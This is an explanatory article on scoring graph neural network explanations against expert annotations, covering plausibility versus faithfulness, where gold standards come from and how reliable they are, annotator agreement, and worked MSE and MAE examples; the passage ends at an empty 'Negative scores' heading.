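# Scoring a model's explanations against expert annotations: error measures, fidelity and concept purity

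## What is being compared: explanations, models and expert annotations

In machine learning, an explanation method estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The parts are usually words for a text classifier, and atoms and bonds for a model that classifies molecules. Two methods can produce different explanations of the same prediction, so anyone who builds or uses them needs a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. The most direct way is to ask experts to mark the parts that should matter and measure how far the explanation departs from their marks. These marks are the gold standard, the annotation that counts as correct. A gold standard can also come from domain knowledge or from a synthetic dataset in which researchers planted the answer.

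Researchers don't only measure closeness to the gold standard. Some scores compare the explanation with the model, without using the expert annotations. Others measure how similar the explanations within a group are. Results sections often report these scores close together, which makes them easy to confuse.

### A molecule as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. One example is a molecule with three fused carbon rings (rings that share a side) and one nitro group, which is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. Without its hydrogens, it has 17 nodes (14 carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens) and 19 edges. A computer stores the graph as an adjacency matrix, a 17-by-17 grid with a 1 wherever a bond joins two atoms and a 0 elsewhere, plus a short list of features for each atom, such as its element.

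Suppose the task is to predict whether the molecule is mutagenic, that is, whether it causes genetic mutations. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on 4,337 molecules labelled for mutagenicity. It cites chemical research from 1991 that links mutagenicity to nitro groups conjugated with electron-attracting elements. It also notes that compounds with three or more fused rings tend to be more mutagenic than compounds with one or two, so a chemist could point to either feature of the example molecule. Most earlier work on this dataset concentrated on the nitro group, which is an example of a motif, a small subgraph that recurs across many inputs. An annotation that follows this work gives a 1 to the nitrogen and the two oxygens and a 0 to all 14 carbons.

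A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks each of its layers into three operations. The network first computes a "message" for each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current vectors and the relation between them, such as the type of bond. Each node then aggregates its neighbours' messages, for instance by adding them. Finally, the network combines that aggregate with the node's old vector to produce a new one. After one layer, an oxygen atom's vector contains information about the nitrogen next to it; after two, about the carbon beyond the nitrogen; and after three, about the neighbouring carbons in the ring. To classify the whole molecule, the network pools the final vectors, often by averaging them, and converts the result into a probability. Each final vector mixes contributions from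 atoms several bonds away, which is a large part of why nobody can work out the reason for a prediction just by inspecting the network.

### Scores, rules and concepts

An importance score is a number that an explanation method gives to a part of the input to express how much that part mattered to the output. For the example molecule, a method might return 17 node scores, 19 edge scores, or both. For text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes the scores for a passage of n tokens (words or pieces of words) as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), with one entry per token.

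Methods compute the scores in different ways. Gradient-based methods calculate how much a small change in each node's features would affect the output. GNNExplainer, proposed by Ying and colleagues, instead searches for a small subgraph that keeps the uncertainty of the trained GNN's prediction as low as possible. The number of subgraphs grows exponentially, so checking them all is infeasible. The method therefore gives each edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and tunes the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps the explanation small. It then discards the edges with low weights and returns the rest as the explanation. Ying and colleagues report that the method picked out nitro groups and ring structures in real molecules without using chemists' annotations in the search.

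A subgraph of this kind is a local explanation because it accounts for one prediction on one molecule. A global explanation describes how the model treats a whole class or dataset. An example is "The model labels a molecule mutagenic if it contains a nitro group", which is essentially the rule that Azzolin and colleagues extracted for the mutagenicity data.

A concept is a group of similar local explanations, or of similar internal activations of the model, that people can read as a single item. Concepts are the intermediate step between thousands of local explanations and one rule. For example, if an explainer groups the nitro subgraphs from 500 molecules together, "nitro group" becomes a concept that a rule can refer to.

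The rule often comes from a surrogate explainer, a simpler model that learns to imitate the original model's outputs and that people read in its place. The surrogate learns to match the GNN's answer for each molecule, even when that answer is wrong. Some surrogates are local. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the original model's behaviour around a single prediction. Others cover a whole dataset, such as the logic-based surrogate of Azzolin and colleagues, which combines concepts with "and", "or" and "not".

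### Agreement with experts, faithfulness and purity

Suppose the GNN classifies the example molecule as mutagenic, and an explanation method gives high scores to the nitro group and low scores to the carbons. A chemist would approve of these scores, but the molecule also has three fused rings, and the GNN may have learned to respond only to those. In that case the explanation is wrong about the model even though it matches the annotation almost perfectly. A correct explanation would highlight the rings and so score badly against the annotation.

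Expert agreement is how closely an explanation matches the gold standard, while faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard statement of this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drawing on earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They call the two properties plausibility and faithfulness, and found that many researchers conflated them or did not specify which one they were testing. The distinction has since become routine in research on language models. For example, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) organise their review of evaluation around it in *Towards Transparent AI*.

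Plausibility differs slightly from expert agreement, although the literature often calls expert agreement "plausibility". Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". A reader can find an explanation convincing without comparing it with any annotation, and an explanation can match an expert's annotations without convincing a lay reader. Scoring explanations against a gold standard is one way to measure plausibility, and probably the most convenient.

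Plausibility and faithfulness need to be kept separate because a plausible but unfaithful explanation can mislead people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached its output. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence. Such explanations are also easy to produce. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce text that resembles them, but that text may have nothing to do with the model's computation.

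From this they conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human gold labels. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Gold labels reflect human assumptions about what the model should do, but an explanation should also work for the model's mistakes. If the GNN labels a harmless molecule mutagenic, the useful explanation points to whatever caused the error, and a chemist's annotation of what makes molecules mutagenic will not contain it.

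An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the maps of content words more convincing, and their decisions would improve, although none of the maps reflected how the classifier worked. Sun calls this property utility and distinguishes it from both plausibility and faithfulness.

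Researchers assess agreement with experts using error measures (mean squared error and mean absolute error) or scores based on ranking and overlap. All of these compare an explanation with an annotation. The calculation doesn't use the model once the explanation exists, so the result can't establish by itself that the explanation is faithful to the model.

Faithfulness has two common families of measures, and neither needs an annotation. Surrogate fidelity is the share of inputs on which a surrogate explainer gives the same output as the model. Removal fidelity is the change in the model's output when researchers delete the parts that the explanation marks as important, or keep only those parts. Both are indirect and rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg trace surrogate fidelity to the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and removal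 fidelity to the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. They do not endorse the second assumption, and it is especially doubtful for graphs. Ying and colleagues point out that in some tasks an edge matters only if another path completes a cycle with it. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of making the yes-or-no judgment found in many earlier papers.

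Concept purity measures how uniform the members of a concept are, usually as the share that carry the concept's most common annotation. If nine of the ten subgraphs in a group are nitro groups and the tenth is a carbon ring, the purity is 0.9. Someone has to label the subgraphs first, but only to identify what each one is. Purity does not measure whether an expert considers the concept important or whether it affects the model's behaviour, so a group of ten carbon rings has a purity of 1.0 even if rings are irrelevant to mutagenicity and to the GNN.

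### Names that change meaning

Explanation supervision trains a model so that its explanations, as well as its predictions, match annotations. According to *MEGAN* (2022), the 2021 method GNES did this for graph neural networks by adding to the training loss the mean absolute error between the model's node and edge explanations and reference explanations. *Global explanation supervision for Graph Neural Networks* (Etemadyrad, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor for brain-imaging data and reports error against human annotations, surrogate fidelity and concept purity in one results section.

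Anyone comparing such results across papers has to check the definitions first, because the same word can stand for different calculations. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists two incompatible definitions of accuracy.

| Name | Where | What the number measures | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Azzolin and colleagues | Share of graphs on which the surrogate and the GNN give the same class | Faithfulness |
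| Fidelity+ and Fidelity− | Li and colleagues | Change in the GNN's predicted probability after removing the important parts (+) or keeping only those (−) | Faithfulness |
| Accuracy | Azzolin and colleagues | Share of graphs whose true class the extracted formulas predict | How well the formulas fit the data |
| Accuracy, first definition | Li and colleagues | Share of the truly important parts that the explanation identifies | Expert agreement |
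| Accuracy, second definition | Li and colleagues | Share of graphs on which the GNN gives the same class when it receives only the explanation | Faithfulness |
| Explanation accuracy | Ying and colleagues | Success in recovering motifs planted in synthetic graphs | Expert agreement |

The survey's second definition is also called "explanation accuracy", a term Ying and colleagues use for something else. Whether a higher or lower score is better also varies. A good explanation should have a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−. The best value for concept purity is 1 for Azzolin and colleagues but 0 in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which measures purity by graph edit distance, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one subgraph into another.

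The word "faithful" is also ambiguous. Azzolin and colleagues call their explainer faithful to the data domain, meaning that its formulas consist of pieces of real input graphs. A formula could meet this condition and still misdescribe the GNN, and they test the match with the GNN separately. Jacovi and Goldberg listed other terms that researchers had used for faithfulness or something close to it, including accountability, transparency, robustness and descriptive accuracy.

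### A six-node example

The arithmetic of these measures is easier to follow on a graph smaller than a molecule, so this example uses a graph with six nodes and three explanations of the same prediction. An expert has marked the first two nodes as important.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert annotation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
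| Explanation B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Explanation A gives its two highest scores to the two nodes the expert marked, but it scores every other node nearly as high. Explanation B consists of six zeros. It is a trivial explanation, meaning one produced without using the model, which makes it a useful baseline. Explanation C puts most of its weight on node 1 but ranks node 3, which the expert did not mark, above node 2, which the expert did.

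The example specifies no model, so it can illustrate agreement with experts but can't show which explanation is faithful. If the GNN's output depended almost entirely on node 1, explanation C would be the most faithful, no matter how far its scores were from the annotation.

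## Where the gold standard comes from and how reliable it is

Every comparison in the six-node example assumed that the expert had marked the right two nodes. In published studies, researchers get these marks in one of four ways: they build a known answer into the data, apply a rule from the field, use the findings of an earlier study, or ask experts to mark each input. What a good score means depends on which method they used.

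### Planted answers

Ying and colleagues planted motifs in synthetic graphs, so they knew in advance which nodes and edges determined the labels. The same idea works with molecules if researchers define the label themselves. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues proposed three such tasks in 2020, and *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (Henderson, Clevert and Montanari, 2021) used them to test two changes to GNN training. In the first task, the network has to predict whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, a flat ring of six carbon atoms. A perfect explanation highlights exactly the atoms of the ring. In the second, it has to predict whether a molecule contains all three of an amine, an ether and a benzene ring.

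Henderson and colleagues scored the explanations on both tasks by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked atom has a higher importance score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Class activation mapping multiplies each atom's final vector by the weights of the network's output layer. With a standard graph convolutional network, it reached 0.99 on the benzene task but only 0.62 on the three-group task, where random scores reached 0.50.

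The 0.62 could reflect what the network learned rather than a failure of the explanation method. The annotation is certainly right about how the labels arose, but the network may have learned to detect only two of the three groups if that was usually enough. *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns* (Poelking, Chessari and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by McCloskey and colleagues that makes this a serious possibility. On synthetic data, a classifier's predictions could look almost perfect by the usual measures while the rule it had learned was badly deficient.

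Planted answers are also a problem when the correct label is "no". A molecule without a benzene ring gets that label because the ring is missing, so there are no atoms to mark. The annotation is all zeros, so an all-zero explanation matches it perfectly, and AUROC is undefined without at least one marked atom.

### Rules from chemistry

For a real property such as mutagenicity, the correct explanation isn't built into the data, so researchers often use a rule such as marking every nitro group. A program can do this for thousands of molecules within seconds. But the rule describes only a tendency, so a harmless molecule with a nitro group gets the same marks as a mutagenic one, and the fused rings of the example molecule get zeros.

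Some rules give graded values. The logP of a compound measures how it divides between octanol, an oily liquid, and water, and a high value means that most of it ends up in the octanol. In 1999 Wildman and Crippen published a way to use an atom's element, neighbours and bond types to estimate how much it contributes to this value. The contributions add up to an estimate for the whole molecule, which makes them attractive as a gold standard for importance scores.

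The third task in the 2020 benchmark also used the Crippen contributions to logP as the gold standard for explanations, but the model was trained to predict measured solubility. Class activation mapping did poorly. Its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the contributions for one type of network and 0.22 for another, compared with about −0.09 for random scores. Henderson and colleagues blamed the task, arguing that solubility correlates with logP but is more complex, so logP will not always explain it. They suggested that training the model on logP itself would be a better test, but they did not run it because they wanted to stay within the benchmark.

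The objection is sound, but it may not explain the whole shortfall. In *MolLedger*, Ji (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between Crippen scores and aqueous solubility, using measurements from the same 2004 collection. This correlation is strong but leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.83²). Ji notes that the usual equation for aqueous solubility also has a term for the melting point, which Crippen scores do not cover. Yet a version of Ji's model trained without the Crippen scores still agreed with them to some extent on this task. The low correlations in the benchmark could therefore also come from the explanation method or from what those networks had learned.

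MolLedger itself uses the Crippen scores for another purpose. It is a GNN that predicts how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolises and excretes a drug. The model gives each atom a score and adds the scores up to make its prediction. Many sets of atom scores have the same sum, so Ji adds a training penalty that favours scores resembling a known chemical pattern, which Ji calls an anchor. For each molecule the penalty is

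2λ(1 − r),

where r is the correlation between the atom scores and the anchor values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For properties that should fall as the anchor rises, such as solubility with the Crippen anchor, the sign of r flips.

Suppose three atoms have anchor values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and λ is 0.1. Atom scores of 1, 2 and 3 follow the same pattern, and their size makes no difference, so r is 1 and there is no penalty. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 have the same sum but the opposite pattern, so r is −1 and the penalty is 0.4.

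Ji trained on the anchors and could not fairly use them to grade the explanations, so the evaluation uses other atom properties. For permeability through a layer of cells, for example, the anchor is the surface area around polar atoms, and the test is whether atoms that donate hydrogen bonds get low scores. Anchoring improved the result, but hydrogen-bond donors are themselves mostly polar atoms, so the test overlaps with the anchor and is a weaker check than it looks.

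A poorly chosen anchor can also make the model's predictions worse. This happened when Crippen scores were used as the anchor for two measures of how fast the liver clears a drug, with which they correlated only weakly (0.15 and 0.12). But predictions of kinetic solubility did not get worse, even though its correlation was just 0.17, so the strength of the correlation alone does not determine whether anchoring does harm.

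### Annotations borrowed from earlier studies

Brain networks have no simple counterpart to the nitro rule, and Etemadyrad and colleagues took their annotations from earlier research. Their first data source was the Human Connectome Project, which provides MRI scans of 1,200 adults aged 22 to 35. They represented each brain as a graph of 68 regions, with edges that are either estimated nerve-fibre connections (the structural version) or correlations between the regions' activity over time (the functional version). The GNN had to tell women from men, and people aged 22 to 29 from people aged 29 to 35.

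The regions expected to matter came from a 2009 study by Gong and colleagues of how age and sex affect anatomical connections in 95 people aged 19 to 85. The Connectome sample covers only 13 of those 66 years, near the young end. A region whose connections weaken between 40 and 80 could show a clear effect of age in the 2009 study but hardly change between 25 and 33. A GNN would then be right to ignore that region when separating the two young groups, even though the annotation marks it. This problem affects the sex annotations less. However, both sets of annotations describe anatomical connections, and Etemadyrad and colleagues also applied them to the functional graphs.

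The two studies also divided the brain differently. Gong and colleagues used the Automated Anatomical Labeling atlas, while the 2024 study used the Desikan-Killiany atlas. To transfer the annotations, Etemadyrad and colleagues replaced each marked region with the closest one in the second atlas. If the two nearest candidates are 9 and 10 millimetres away, only the first is marked, even if the original region covered parts of both. An explanation that highlights the second region instead of the first then disagrees with the annotation on two of the 68 regions. Two marked regions can also merge into one if they share a nearest neighbour.

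The annotations for autism have a different weakness. The scans came from ABIDE, which pools brain imaging from many sites, and cover 539 autistic people and 573 controls. The gold standard is ten edges, five for each class. Etemadyrad and colleagues describe them as biomarkers extracted by Kunda, Zhou and colleagues (2020) in the preprint *Improving multi-site autism classification based on site-dependence minimisation and second-order functional connectivity*.

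Kunda and colleagues took those biomarkers from trained classifiers. They fitted linear models that gave each connection between brain regions a weight. A positive weight pushed the prediction towards autism and a negative one towards the control group. They trained the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the people each time, and listed the 50 largest weights from each round. They ranked connections by how many of the ten lists they appeared in, and broke ties by the average size of the weight. The best accuracy they reported was 73%.

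The gold standard for autism is an explanation of another model that also learned from ABIDE. If the GNN's explanation matches it, the two models probably rely on similar connections. This could be because those connections matter in autism, or because both models picked up the same quirk of the data. In ABIDE, for example, Kunda and colleagues found that the connection measurements depended on which site had scanned the person (p-values below 0.00001), and they tested a correction for it. They offered their list to neuroimaging researchers for further analysis rather than as a gold standard.

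Their sample of 1,035 people also makes up most of the ABIDE data. Over the ten rounds, everyone's data helped to select the top connections. Any test set that Etemadyrad and colleagues drew from ABIDE is therefore likely to include people whose diagnoses shaped the annotation. Because the GNN trained on that annotation, a little information about the test set could have leaked into its training.

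There may have been a second change of atlas. Kunda and colleagues used a 200-region atlas by default and also tried the 110-region Harvard-Oxford atlas, while the 2024 study describes the ten edges in terms of Harvard-Oxford.

### One annotation per class or one per example

Etemadyrad and colleagues gave every brain in a class the same annotation. This is possible because an atlas aligns the brains, so region 12 is the same region in every graph. But atom 12 may be a carbon in one molecule and an oxygen in another, so a statement about a whole class of molecules has to refer to motifs, which a program then has to find in each molecule.

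Annotating by class saves a great deal of work, since one list of regions covers hundreds of people, but it assumes that the same evidence fits everyone. This is a strong assumption for autism, where Kunda and colleagues describe wide variation between patients in both behaviour and brain anatomy. If the GNN recognises one patient by an unusual connection, a correct local explanation will not match the list for the class.

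Researchers also have to build a class explanation to compare with the class annotation, by combining the explanations of individual predictions. Etemadyrad and colleagues tried the minimum, the maximum and the average of the individual scores, as well as a logic-based method. Suppose a region that the annotation marks with a 1 has scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 in three people. Its class score is 0.1 with the minimum, 0.4 with the average and 0.9 with the maximum. The region therefore looks unimportant with the minimum and important with the maximum, although the GNN is the same.

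When each class has only one annotation, researchers who train on it have no others to hold back for testing the model's explanations. The 2024 study reports that its explanations improved on all three datasets, but it scored them against the same annotations it had used in training. With annotations for individual examples, researchers can hold some back and check whether the explanations also match annotations that weren't used in training.

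### Marks made by experts

Experts can also mark each input directly. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *xFraud* for a GNN that detects fraudulent purchases on eBay. Its graphs link transactions to buyers, email addresses, shipping addresses and payment methods. The researchers randomly selected 41 groups of connected transactions, 18 built around a fraudulent purchase and 23 around a legitimate one. The groups contained 1,591 nodes and 3,344 edges in total, and people rated how important the nodes were. eBay has published the annotated sample and the evaluation results.

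The annotators rated nodes, but the explanation method scored edges, so Rao and colleagues had to convert the node ratings into edge ratings. They tried several ways, and the choice can change the gold standard. Suppose one edge joins nodes rated 3 and 0, and another joins two nodes rated 1. Averaging the ratings makes the first edge more important (1.5 against 1), while taking the lower rating makes the second more important (1 against 0). The explanation method also gave each connection two weights, one for each direction. Because people find it hard to think about direction when they rate a graph, Rao and colleagues kept only the larger weight.

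Edge betweenness measures how many of the shortest paths through a graph use a given edge. It depends only on the shape of the graph, not on the fraud detector, yet it matched the annotators' five most important edges about as well as GNNExplainer did, with hit rates of 0.455 and 0.448 respectively. One possible reason is that people looking at a drawing of a graph tend to notice its hubs and bridges, in which case part of the gold standard reflects how the graph looks.

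Poelking and colleagues had better conditions for their annotations. They studied small molecules that bind to proteins, and their experts could inspect X-ray structures showing how each molecule sat in the protein. For every molecule that bound, the experts marked the atoms involved in the interaction they thought drove the binding. They did this before any machine learning, so the models could not have influenced their choices. The researchers then projected the marks and the models' atom scores onto the same maps of the binding sites, and the correlations between the two ranged from 0.58 to 0.95.

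The experts made even these annotations by looking at molecules that bound, and nobody systematically checked their marks against molecules that did not. An expert might mark an acid group as the reason for binding when other molecules with the same group had failed to bind. Poelking and colleagues suggest this as one reason why models that agreed closely with the experts did not necessarily predict accurately. The model with the highest correlation (0.95) was worse at separating binders from non-binders (AUROC 0.77) than a model with a correlation of only 0.74 (AUROC 0.89).

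Direct marking takes a lot of expert effort, so some researchers ask experts for less. Henderson and colleagues had medicinal chemists choose between explanations from different models. The choices show which explanation the chemists prefer, but they don't provide an atom-by-atom annotation for scoring later explanations.

### How far annotators agree

When several experts mark the same input, researchers can measure how well the experts agree. The simplest measure is the share of parts on which two experts made the same decision. This is misleading for explanations because most parts are unimportant, and two experts can agree on those without agreeing on anything that matters. For example, the 110 regions in the Harvard-Oxford atlas make 5,995 possible connections. If two experts each mark ten connections and have none in common, they still agree on 5,975, or 99.7%.

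Chance-corrected measures deal with this by asking how much agreement there would be if each person placed the same number of marks at random. The best-known measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. For the two experts with ten connections each, kappa is about −0.002. Related measures, such as Krippendorff's alpha, can handle more than two annotators.

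Suppose two chemists annotate the 17-atom molecule from the previous section. Chemist A marks the three atoms of the nitro group, and chemist B marks those three plus the carbon the group is attached to. They agree on 16 of the 17 atoms, a proportion of 0.94. If they marked the same numbers of atoms at random, both would mark a given atom with probability 3/17 × 4/17, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 14/17 × 13/17, so their expected agreement would be 0.67. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or 0.82. The table also compares chemist A with two other colleagues.

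| Compared with chemist A (nitro group, 3 atoms) | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist B: nitro group and the attached carbon | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Chemist C: three carbons in one ring | 0.65 | 0.71 | −0.21 |
| Chemist D: all 14 ring carbons | 0.00 | 0.29 | −0.41 |

Kappa penalises a near miss, such as marking the neighbouring carbon, as much as marking an atom at the far end of the molecule. It also does not distinguish a careless annotator from one with a different but reasonable view. Chemist D has the lowest value in the table, for example, but the fused rings D marked are a recognised sign of mutagenicity.

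Disagreement between experts limits the score that an explanation can reach. Suppose a share p of all experts would mark a certain atom, and the gold standard comes from one expert picked at random. If an explanation gives the atom a score s, its average squared error is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s².

The average error is smallest when s equals p, where it is p(1 − p). If three-quarters of experts would mark the atom, no explanation can have an average error below about 0.19. If the experts are evenly split, the limit is 0.25. When two explanation methods are both close to this limit, the difference between them may mean little, since another expert's marks could reverse their order.

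Researchers can average the experts' marks instead, which removes the arithmetic limit but creates another problem. Suppose two chemists mark the nitro group and two mark the 14 ring carbons. Every atom in the molecule then has an average of 0.5. An explanation that gives every atom 0.5 matches this gold standard perfectly, although it doesn't show which atoms matter and all four chemists would reject it. Keeping the individual annotations avoids this problem and lets researchers score each expert against the others to see how well a person does on the same measure.

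### Several valid explanations

Experts may also disagree because more than one answer is right. Biphenyl consists of two benzene rings joined by a bond, and either ring is enough to answer the question "Does it contain a benzene ring?" If the gold standard marks all 12 carbons, an explanation that highlights one ring is sufficient but includes only half of them.

One remedy is to accept either ring and keep the better of the two scores. This makes the test easier to pass by luck. In biphenyl, every carbon belongs to one ring or the other, so an explanation with an AUROC of 0.3 against the first ring has 0.7 against the second, and the better score can never fall below 0.5. A similar effect may explain why random scores reached 0.61 on the benzene task in Henderson and colleagues' experiments, instead of the expected 0.50. Whatever the cause, one of their methods scored 0.68 on that task,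 which is only 0.07 better than random scores rather than 0.18.

Models add to the ambiguity. Poelking and colleagues cite work by Sheridan in which standard models gave similar predictions of a molecule's activity but attributed it to different atoms. Similarly, Ji proves that for any set of positive weights on the atoms, a sufficiently large version of MolLedger can produce the same predictions while dividing each one in proportion to those weights. If the prediction for a three-atom molecule is 6, one version could assign 2, 2 and 2 to the atoms, and another could assign 4, 1 and 1. Both sets add up exactly to the prediction, which is the property Ji uses to measure faithfulness. The Crippen anchor favours the division that looks more familiar to a chemist.

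## Mean squared and mean absolute error over nodes and edges

The most direct way to score an explanation against a gold standard is to subtract one from the other, part by part, and average the differences. Scores that are too high would cancel scores that are too low, so the differences need some treatment first. Mean squared error (MSE) squares each difference, and mean absolute error (MAE) drops its sign. For a graph with N nodes, where node i has importance score sᵢ and annotation yᵢ,

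MSE = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

MAE = (1/N) Σ |sᵢ − yᵢ|.

Both are 0 for a perfect match, and lower is better.

In the six-node example, the expert marked nodes 1 and 2. Explanation A is 0.4 too low on node 1, 0.5 too low on node 2 and 0.4 too high on each of the other four. The squared differences add up to 1.05 and the absolute differences to 2.5. Dividing by six gives an MSE of 0.175 and an MAE of 0.417.

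| | Explanation A | Explanation B (all zeros) | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.175 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| MAE | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.200 |

The empty explanation B has a lower MAE than A, even though A gives its two highest scores to the right nodes. A has the lower MSE, because squaring turns a difference of 0.4 into 0.16 but leaves a difference of 1 unchanged, so A's six moderate errors add up to less than B's two complete misses. C has the lowest error on both measures, although it wrongly ranks node 3 above node 2, which A does not.

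For edges, the scores form an N-by-N matrix with one entry for each pair of nodes, and the formulas stay the same except that the average runs over pairs. The choice of which pairs to include can change the result a great deal. The 17-atom molecule from the first section has 19 bonds. Suppose an annotation marks its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds and an explanation gives every bond a zero. Averaged over the 19 bonds, the error is 2/19, or 0.105. Averaged over all 136 pairs of atoms, most of which have no bond, it is 2/136, or 0.015.

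### The bound between the two errors

If no difference is larger than 1, MSE cannot exceed MAE, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. MSE also cannot be smaller than the square of MAE, because the average of some squares is at least the square of their average. Together these give

MAE² ≤ MSE ≤ MAE.

Explanation A is close to the lower limit (0.174) because its six errors are nearly equal. Explanation B is at the upper limit because each of its errors is either 0 or 1.

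More generally, for scores of any size, MSE is at most D × MAE, where D is the largest absolute difference between a score and its annotation. Dividing a published MSE by the MAE from the same experiment therefore gives a lower bound on D. If the result is above 1, at least one score differs from its annotation by more than the distance between "unimportant" and "important".

### Constant scores and sparse annotations

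An explanation that gives every node the same score c says nothing about which nodes matter, but it can still have a low error. Suppose the annotation marks a share p of the nodes with a 1 and the rest with a 0. The constant is off by 1 − c on the marked nodes and by c on the others, so

MSE = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c².

This is the previous section's formula for disagreeing experts, with p as a share of nodes instead of experts. Its slope with respect to c is 2(c − p), so the best constant is again p, which gives an error of p(1 − p).

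For MAE, the same constant has an error of p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p + c(1 − 2p). When the annotation marks fewer than half the nodes, as most do in practice, this error grows with c. The best constant is then 0, the empty explanation, with an error of p.

In the 17-atom molecule with three marked atoms, scoring every atom zero gives an MSE and an MAE of 0.176, and scoring every atom 3/17 lowers the MSE to 0.145. If the nitro group belonged to a molecule of 100 atoms, scoring every atom zero would give an error of only 0.03. Errors are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different shares of marked parts. An error of 0.05 can be excellent on one dataset and worse than that of all zeros on another.

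Two other trivial explanations are useful because their errors don't depend on p. A constant score of 0.5 has an MSE of 0.25 and an MAE of 0.5 against any annotation made of zeros and ones. Scores drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 have an expected MSE of 0.333 and an expected MAE of 0.5.

One correction is to divide the error by that of the best constant. In the six-node example, p is 1/3, so the best constant has an MSE of 0.222. Explanation A's error is 21% lower than that, C's is 35% lower, and B's is 50% higher. Another is to calculate the error separately for marked and unmarked nodes and average the two, which gives the few marked nodes as much total weight as the unmarked ones.

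| Balanced error | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C | Constant of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.183 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.278 |
| MAE | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.500 |

The empty explanation no longer beats A on either measure. A also now scores better than C on balanced MSE, because C almost entirely misses one of the two marked nodes. With balanced MAE, every constant explanation with a value between 0 and 1 scores exactly 0.5, so a uniformly low explanation has no advantage.

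### Scale and normalisation

An annotation of 1 means that an expert marked the node, not that the node contributed one unit of anything. Importance scores do have units, which vary by method. A gradient, for example, measures the change in the output per unit of change in an activation and can be 0.001 or 40. Subtracting an annotation from a score makes sense only after both are on a common scale, and the rescaling often causes much of the error.

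MSE splits into three parts that show how much. Let s̄ be the average score, σₛ and σ_y the standard deviations of the scores and the annotation, and r the correlation between them. Then

MSE = (s̄ − p)² + (σₛ − σ_y)² + 2σₛσ_y(1 − r).

The first part comes from scores that are too high or too low overall, the second from scores that vary too much or too little, and the third from scores in the wrong pattern.

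| | Wrong average | Wrong spread | Wrong pattern | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.014 | 0.156 | 0.005 | 0.175 |
| Explanation B | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Explanation C | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.103 | 0.143 |

Nearly 90% of A's error comes from squeezing its scores into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and almost none from the pattern. C's error is mostly about the pattern. (B has no pattern to get wrong, since all its scores are equal.)

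Normalisation can therefore reverse the result. One common method divides all scores by the largest one. Another, min-max normalisation, subtracts the smallest score and then divides by the range, so that the scores run from 0 to 1. Both methods would divide zero by zero on B, so the table leaves B unnormalised.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, original scores | 0.175 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
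| MSE, divided by the largest | 0.301 | 0.333 | 0.140 |
| MSE, min-max | 0.042 | 0.333 | 0.140 |
| MAE, original scores | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| MAE, divided by the largest | 0.472 | 0.333 | 0.185 |
| MAE, min-max | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.185 |

With min-max normalisation, A goes from last place on MAE to first. Its scores still rank the nodes in the same order, so a measure that depends only on order, such as AUROC, would not change. A drawback of min-max normalisation is that it stretches any set of scores to fill the whole range, even when every node matters about equally and the differences are noise.

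### Negative scores

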